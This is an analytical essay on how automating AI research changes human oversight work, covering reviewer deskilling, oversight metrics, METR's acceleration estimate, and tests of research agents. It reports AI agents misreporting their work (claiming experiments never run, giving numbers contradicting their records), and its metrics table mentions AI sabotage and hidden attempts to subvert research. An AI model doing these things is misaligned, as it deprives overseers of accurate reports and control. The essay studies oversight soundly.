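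Other developers report gains. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what kinds of work they could do only with AI. About 37% described such work, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. They also wrote down standards and background knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that agents could use them. These notes would help new colleagues too. But people are poor judges of how much they have learned, and developers who can produce something with AI's help may not be able to check it.

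### Regular unaided work and rotation

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The engineer who spends 4 hours on a change by hand and 1.2 hours with agents can finish 33 changes in a 40-hour week using agents. If she reserves 4 of those hours for unaided work, she finishes 31, a modest loss of about 7%.

She should spend those hours on the skills she needs for supervision. Remembering the exact wording of commands matters less now than working out why a run failed, so she could diagnose one failed run a week herself before asking an agent.

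People may not keep to such a rule. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after clearer warnings. They were paid crowd workers, who had less reason than an employee to care about learning. But an engineer with a deadline would face the same temptation, so providing a machine with no agent installed would be more reliable than trusting engineers not to use one.

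Bainbridge recommends simulators when hands-on time is impractical. An AI company could build one cheaply from its own archive by giving engineers the code and logs from old failures and hiding the explanations. The engineers would then get practice with faults they might otherwise meet once in several years. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the exercises should teach general methods of searching for faults as well as particular answers.

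In a rotation, people take turns away from supervising agents. In a team of five, a different engineer might spend each week on a project without agents, which is long enough to plan an experiment and see it through. At the rates above, the team would finish about 143 changes a week instead of 167, a loss of 14%. It would also spend time on handovers, because whoever returns to supervision has to catch up on what the agents have done. The case for rotation rests on Bainbridge's general point that knowledge comes from use, though she does not discuss rotation itself.

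### Training people whose first tasks agents now do

New staff at Anthropic usually begin with tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. Later they receive a goal and choose the method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude can now do most of the specified tasks and much of the work where only the goal is given. One employee wrote that they would be "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had produced what Claude did in a day or two with little help. A company that gives all such work to Claude will still need people who can do the senior work in ten years.

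*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", in which a learner never acquires the skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. It adds "mis-skilling", in which people absorb the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. For example, a new engineer might learn from agents' code that skipping batches is a normal way to save time.

Newcomers also lose contact with the people who could correct them. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 participants described asking AI instead of senior colleagues how to write something. They still asked seniors about a project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Most participants thought they learned less deeply with AI. The simpler questions had also shown seniors what a junior had misunderstood, though seniors may welcome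 getting fewer of them.

The direct remedy is to keep some beginners' tasks for beginners. A new engineer could find the idle processors in the slow training program herself, fix the delay, and only then compare her solution with an agent's. A senior colleague could then give her a version that skips every fifth batch and ask what is wrong with it. This might take her two days and her colleague an hour or two, whereas an agent does the work in an hour. If she spent two days a week on such exercises for her first year, the company would spend 40% of that year's salary on training. It would get that money back only if she stayed, and a competitor could avoid the expense by hiring her afterwards. Companies therefore have reason to train fewer people than the industry needs.

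A less demanding option would be to have beginners use AI differently. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything, and scored 65% compared with 39%. If the difference is real, they needed about 13% more time to gain that understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer learning modes meant to encourage this kind of use. The guidance should change as people improve, because what helps a beginner can hinder someone who already understands the subject.

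### Making agents' research readable

Skilled people still need to see what the agents did, and if they see only the finished result, they can't guide the work while it is going on. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* sets out a research programme on how people can understand and steer such work. It argues against calling human review a bottleneck, because the natural response to a bottleneck is to remove it.

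Oversight is hardest in research without a fixed end point. Anyone can check whether a training program runs faster, but agents investigating why a model has become less honest might follow 30 lines of enquiry and abandon 25 of them. A more readable record might show all 30 lines as a branching map, with the reason for dropping each of the 25, and the agents could wait at the main forks for a person to choose which line to follow.

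The agenda divides the task into infrastructure that records the work accurately, interfaces that present it, and frameworks, meaning shared concepts and habits for thinking about it. It also calls for user studies in which researchers would plant problems in records of agents' work and measure which displays help people notice them. These studies matter because a tool can be popular without improving anyone's judgement. For example, an overwhelmed researcher might like a short list of options and not notice that the agents left out the best one.

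Making the agents' work readable may also slow them down. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace the person can follow, even when others would be more efficient. She also wondered whether a display could be too clear. People remember information better if they have had to think about it, so an engineer who reads only perfect summaries may learn little about the system.

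### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that automate AI research. Four track how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving: test scores, gains in computing efficiency, the uses of computing power, and computing power's share of research spending. The other ten also relate to oversight.

| What the company measures | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
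|---|---|---|
| Results of people, AI, and both together on the same research tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Gradual change, because different people take part each time |
| Staged sabotage by an AI model told to attempt it | The share that reviewers and monitors catch | How often a model would try this unprompted |
| Tests for deception, cheating and similar behaviour | How closely people need to watch a model | Behaviour that appears only in long, real projects |
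| Surveys of staff | Whether AI helps people with checking | Mistakes in people's estimates of their own work |
| AI's part in major decisions | How much checking people did before following its advice | Influence that staff play down, and whether the decision was good |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on review | How hard people were thinking |
| Faults in AI-generated work | How many get past each kind of review | Faults that nobody ever finds |
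| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Attempts that the AI system hides |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether enough qualified people remain | Whether those people do any checking |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Which actions no person has to review | Easy exceptions and careless approvals |

Time spent checking is one of the easier things to measure, since software could categorize what is on a researcher's screen, although staff may object to the intrusion. But total hours can mislead. Suppose the engineer doubles her weekly checking from 8 hours to 16 and spends the other 24 producing changes with agents. At 0.4 hours per change, she produces 60 a week, so each gets 16 minutes of checking, compared with 48 when she produced ten a week by hand. A company that reported only the checking hours would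 seem to have doubled its oversight.

The count of faults that slipped past review comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort. It includes only the faults that later checks find, so it can stay flat while more faults get past review. A company would record 10 faults a month if 20 got past review and later checks found half of them, but also if 40 got past and later checks found only a quarter. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a fault, which is harder for the analysis of an experiment than for code.

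A permission list is quick to compile because a company must already decide what its agents can access. The list for the training-program agents might record that a named person approves every full run, but it can't show whether that person reads the requests first. It also can't show how reliable the agents are, and a more reliable agent may need less supervision for the same action.

The metrics are more useful in combination. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while more faults slip through, the company has more reason to worry than either trend would give it alone. But most of these signs appear only after the automation has happened. The companies also collect the data themselves, so outsiders would have to check some of it.

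None of the ten directly measures how well people can find faults without help. To test this, a company could twice a year give each of 30 reviewers 20 planted faults to find, ten with AI assistance and ten without. One person's score would be too noisy to be useful, but a fall in the team's unaided score from 60% to 45% between tests would be hard to explain by chance if the faults were equally difficult both times. If the team's score with AI stayed the same, ordinary review figures might not reveal the decline. From the test, the company would know that its reviewers had come to depend on the AI, and could give them more unaided work before the AI missed something important.

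## Whether to expect the shift

Training reviewers and testing their unaided skill makes sense only if people at AI companies will spend their time overseeing agents. Such plans are based on a forecast that, as AI systems generate more of their own improvements, the people who build them will spend less of their working time making improvements and more directing and checking. Making an improvement includes having the idea, writing the code and running the experiments. Directing means choosing problems, objectives and limits. Checking covers review, audits and supervision.

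This is a forecast about how people divide their time. It could come true whether AI companies employ more people or fewer, and even if oversight gets worse, as it does when an engineer doubles her checking hours but produces six times as many changes. It would fail if AI systems never became good at coming up with research ideas, because people would then keep doing the most important part of each improvement themselves. It would also fail if AI systems took over directing and checking too. Someone who expects the shift may still think companies should prevent it.

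### Extending the trend in delegated work

The shift has already begun, which is the simplest reason to expect it. Agents write most of the code at the leading companies, and by September Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

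Such dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The table takes February's share as 1% and extends the rise in three ways, all of which fit the two measurements.

| Assumed course after September | Claude leads half the work | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The share rises by the same number of points each month | After about 7 months | After about 18 months |
| The ratio of work Claude leads to other work grows by the same factor each month | After about 2 months | After about 6 months |
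| The share levels off at 40% | Never | Never |

There is also a reason to expect progress to level off. Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants who expected slow progress suspected that the tasks AI takes over early are unusually easy to define, describe and score. If so, rapid progress on those tasks only means that AI reaches the next obstacle sooner.

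The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related argument about software engineering in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the work before AI. AI shrinks that part, while deciding and delivering arguably expand.

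Narayanan uses this to explain why AI has not replaced software engineers, but it also supports the forecast about how they will spend their time. If execution shrinks from a third of the week to almost nothing, deciding and delivering will fill nearly all of it. He and Todd therefore agree on where people's work is moving, but disagree about whether AI will go on to take over the other two-thirds.

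### AutoML as a precedent

AI researchers have automated part of their own job before. They used to try out model settings by hand. With automated machine learning (AutoML), they specified which settings a program could try, how to score them and how much computing power it could use, and the program ran the trials. The researchers still directed the search and judged the result, so this was the same shift on a small scale.

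Narayanan uses AutoML to argue that some claims about self-improvement are overstated. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when a language model had only suggested many adjustments and a program had kept those that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the settings, or hyperparameters, that AutoML tunes. People use the same term for this as they would for an AI system that replaced the creativity of the whole worldwide community of AI researchers. He also says that each generation of programming tools since machine code made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of programmers has grown by a factor of something like 10,000 because there was so much more software to write.

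AutoML is a limited precedent because its programs could search only the space that a person had defined. They could not define a better one, so they could never take over the researcher's remaining work. Agents such as Karpathy's can at least attempt that work. AutoML is good evidence that automating trial and error need not push researchers out, but it is weak evidence about whether they will keep the rest of the job.

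### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents do a large part of the research, AI progress should have sped up. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most thorough outside attempt to find out whether it has. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

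METR did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models, but it received their benchmark scores. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before it is released to the public, or even if it never is.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

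The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The baseline is also uncertain because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

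The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. After considering other evidence, most of the METR team settled on roughly a doubling for Anthropic, though the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. These figures describe well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks involved.

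A doubling of progress would not by itself show that people's work has changed. Hiring can also speed up a company, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. New techniques can speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented that technique without help from agents.

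The forecast therefore depends less on the 1.9 than on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks that other factors besides AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, AI supplies 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate of 1, so Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate without it. If the overall figure were actually 1.4, the same 80% share would mean AI was adding only 0.32.

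METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagree on AI's share. It is also the number outsiders are least able to check, since Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra points out. The redactions also cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

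METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Readers have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

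### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled progress overall, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her argument starts from effective compute, a measure of capability that multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose progress used to be 10 points a year, of which growth in compute supplied 4 and better algorithms 6. To reach 20 points with compute growing as before, algorithms have to supply 16, so they must improve 2.7 times as fast:

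16 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7

Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, because ideas need testing and tests need computing power. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally and combine in this way:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power for experiments, the labour input must then rise about 7 times, which is the square of 2.7. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times. She raises her final estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new idea then takes more work.

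The result depends heavily on the exponents that the formula gives to labour and computing power. Researchers need to be only 4 times as productive if labour has an exponent of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, but 26 times as productive if the exponents are swapped. Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain.

She notes it matches what employees report. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the company's best internal model was speeding up their own work, and the average answer for October was a factor of about 12. METR regarded these polls as very loose evidence. In July, Kwa (2026) had concluded from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good as the old.

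If researchers' output rose tenfold, then by Amdahl's law at most a tenth of their old job could still take as long as it used to. Agents would have to do or greatly speed up almost everything else, including part of the directing and checking. If output doubled, up to half of the job could stay as it was. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

One researcher told METR that AI lets staff try far more ideas, some of which would once have gone untested because coding each one took a day or two. Such a researcher spends less time implementing and more time deciding which results to examine further. Researchers also told METR of "signs of life" in the most important parts of model training, though AI cannot yet contribute much there on its own. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's argument about automation risk for overlooking that AI might speed up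 research substantially before it could do all of it. This now seems to be happening, so the shift in people's work can come before full recursive self-improvement.

### Whether agents can do open-ended research

Sceptics reply that speed on well-specified tasks is irrelevant, because progress depends on judgement that agents lack. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished AI paper, so the agent could not look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

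They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional processor time and full web access. It completed all the engineering without human help. The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both without hesitation.

The agents had more trouble pursuing ideas than coming up with them. They proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. As instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later named and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding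 caveats to their findings when they should have started again.

A person who read the results after the first day could have told the agents to use better data. The experiment therefore supports a version of the shift in which people intervene during the work, and counts against one in which they only pose the question and check the finished paper.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own Codex software, and nearly all of the failures recurred. The alternative, blind peer review, also has serious faults. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the second would have rejected about half of those the first accepted.

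Tests of newer models had similar results. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, spending an average of about 14 hours on each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

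The newest models did much better on that check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. But the grader also ran on GPT-6 Astra, so people should confirm its lead. The overall standard was strict, since missing any one condition meant failure, and most of the problems came from physics, chemistry and quantum computing. The study therefore supports the claim that scientists must check agents' papers more strongly than the claim that agents contribute little to them.

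*Into the Unknown* specified the direction of each project. An October experiment, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), left that choice to the AI system as well. Two other AI models reviewed the five resulting papers. One judged all five good enough for a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference. The other was stricter and would have accepted none for a main conference. Both gave higher marks for correctness than for novelty, and 19 of the 20 reviews called the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. This is weak evidence, because no human expert graded the papers, but it fits the idea that agents produce correct results more easily than interesting ones.

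### Anthropic's test of the next step

A finished paper reflects many abilities at once, so Anthropic tried to isolate judgement by looking at single decisions. It picked 129 moments in work sessions from January to March 2026 where a researcher took the work in a wrong direction. It showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea.

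Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Neither 64% nor 20% says how the model compares with people in general. Suppose that a session contains only moments like these two kinds and that every comparison has a winner. Claude would then choose better than the researcher overall only if more than 68% of the moments were of the kind where the researcher went wrong:

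0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50

Hindsight also distorts both figures. Where the researcher had taken a detour, the judge knew it had failed, so a suggestion could win just by being different. At the strong moments, the judge knew the researcher's choice had worked.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the researchers' choices were the same for both models. It is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Anthropic reads it as an early sign that research judgement is improving, which seems fair. In everyday work, the result suggests a researcher should ask Claude for a second opinion but not follow it automatically. That opinion would help most when her own plan was poor, although she could not know in advance when that was.

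### How much judgement progress needs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two answers to the objection from judgement. The first is that progress rarely depends on great insights. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, each person would direct far more work than before. The second is that judgement may be one more ability that AI lacks at first and later gains, as happened with explaining jokes.

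Some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found were in this ordinary work. The agents were bad at noticing that a dataset was too small or that an approach had reached a dead end, though neither requires exceptional insight. Anthropic's own 64% figure suggests that models are improving at such choices.

Narayanan doubts that the improvement will extend to creativity, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a program can verify. Such tasks can still be hard. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but once someone writes it in a formal language, software can check every step. Agents can therefore make thousands of attempts without anyone judging each one. No program can check in the same way whether a research question was worth asking.

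However, the line between the two kinds of task can move. Lee and colleagues asked scientists for their conditions in advance, which turned open research questions into tasks a program can grade. They present the result as a testing ground for training better agents, so it may also help remove the weakness it measures. People would still have to write the conditions, which is a form of directing.

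### Whether the new roles would last

An AI system with good research judgement could also set objectives and audit results. People's move into those roles might then be brief. *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures:

- The trend stalls, and today's abilities spread through the economy. Anthropic thinks this unlikely.
- AI does most of the development, while people set the directions and judge the results. Anthropic believes that this is where the evidence points.
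- AI systems build their own successors. Computing power then sets the pace, and people probably put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a growing "virtual lab".

People are still checking in all three cases, though in the last only because the company chooses to keep them on. Anthropic also admits that people might fail to build the tools needed to tell whether the systems were becoming safer or more dangerous.

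The CSET workshop found that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four ways of picturing it, each with different consequences for human work.

| Picture | What happens to research | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI's boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold | Less and less, until they hardly take part in the research or understand it |
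| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the gains are too small to keep feeding further gains | Probably direct and check for as long as the plateau lasts |
| Amdahl's law | AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot, for example, invent new research programmes | Stay closely involved, because their work sets the pace |
| Expanding pie | Every advance creates a need for new kinds of human contribution | Stay central, while their tasks keep changing |

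The forecast holds in the last three scenarios, although in the expanding pie scenario the new tasks might include making things in ways nobody does today. In the explosion scenario, it holds only for a while.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle in advance which view is right, because each side can explain away results that the other expects. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one person saw a limit to their general intelligence and another saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. Similarly, those who expect fast progress can cite the doubling that METR found, while those who expect a plateau can reply that it concerns well-specified tasks.

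Even so, the finding changed some minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the CSET report, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson writes that he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did, but is only moderately more inclined to think that progress would then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that computing power could still become a limit later. The benefits of some new algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs.

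*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. If METR is right, the period in which people mainly direct and check AI's work could be short, and a company that spends three years training overseers might finish too late.

Unreliable agents would lengthen the period in which people have to check AI work. Narayanan's team compared models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that is right 70% of the time always succeeded at the same 70% of tasks, a company could safely leave those tasks to it, but if it failed unpredictably, someone would have to check all its work. Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators,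 who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

### Whether approval would become a formality

People might also keep their titles and still sign approvals after their judgement had stopped affecting anything. Participants in the CSET workshop thought close oversight of automated research was possible in principle but would probably decline in practice, because the research would produce fewer results that people can read and competition would leave less time to read them.

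Faster progress adds to this pressure even if every audit stays as thorough as before. Suppose a company used to release a new generation of models every twelve months and spent six weeks auditing each one, or about 12% of the cycle. At 1.9 times the old pace, a generation takes a little over six months, and the same audit takes up 22% of the cycle. Managers who accepted the earlier delay may ask for a shorter audit. If auditors cut it to three weeks, it takes up about the same share of the cycle as before, but they have half as long to find a fault.

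The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are evidence that human decisions still matter, because both companies stopped valuable work. But both pauses followed serious incidents, when the reasons to stop were hard to ignore. Stronger evidence would be reviewers regularly rejecting changes or delaying models before anything goes wrong. If reviewers gave formal approval without such refusals, the forecast would be correct only in that people recorded their working hours as checking.

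### Whether companies should want it

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, say they think the field is wrong to aim for AI that improves itself. They propose that people and AI systems choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, so that people's understanding grows along with the AI's ability.

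Co-improvement differs from a division of labour in which agents make the improvements and people check them. In the training-program example, an engineer who only directs and checks writes down a goal in the evening and reads the results the next morning. Under co-improvement, she and the agent would investigate the idle processors together, compare explanations and plan the trial. She would learn how the new loader works, and she could object to skipping batches as soon as the agent suggested it. Working this way would also help preserve the skills people lose when agents do everything.

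Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster as well as safer. People reached past breakthroughs through many smaller results and wrong turns, and Weston and Foerster argue that a human and an AI with different strengths should find the next ones sooner. Developers improved AI's coding by measuring and training that skill, and they could improve its collaboration the same way. Weston and Foerster also quote supporters of autonomous learning who concede that it gives people fewer opportunities to step in and so requires more trust.

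The claim about safety is more persuasive than the claim about speed. Weston and Foerster offer no experiment in which a joint team beats agents working alone. Anthropic's April project partly supports them, because the agents did better when people gave them different broad directions but worse when they had to follow a prescribed sequence of steps. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. Once it does, a company that waits for its researchers to follow every step will fall behind one that doesn't, unless both accept the same limit.

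That is one reason some people want the whole industry to slow down. On September 12, while METR was still working in the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report. Mowshowitz goes much further: he thinks full RSI on the present schedule would probably kill everyone, and argues that the laboratories could choose to stop or others could stop them.

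The usual objection to a slowdown by careful companies is that it lets careless ones catch up. Anthropic accepts this in *When AI builds itself*. It could pause alone immediately, but believes this would mainly change who is in front. A meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could gain the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

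A slowdown would give people longer to learn how to direct and check agents, but engineers would not go back to writing code by hand, since agents would still be better at it. In the audit example, the audit would still take six weeks, but at the old pace that would again be 12% of the cycle. Verifying the agreement would also create a new kind of checking, in which inspectors look for undeclared training runs.
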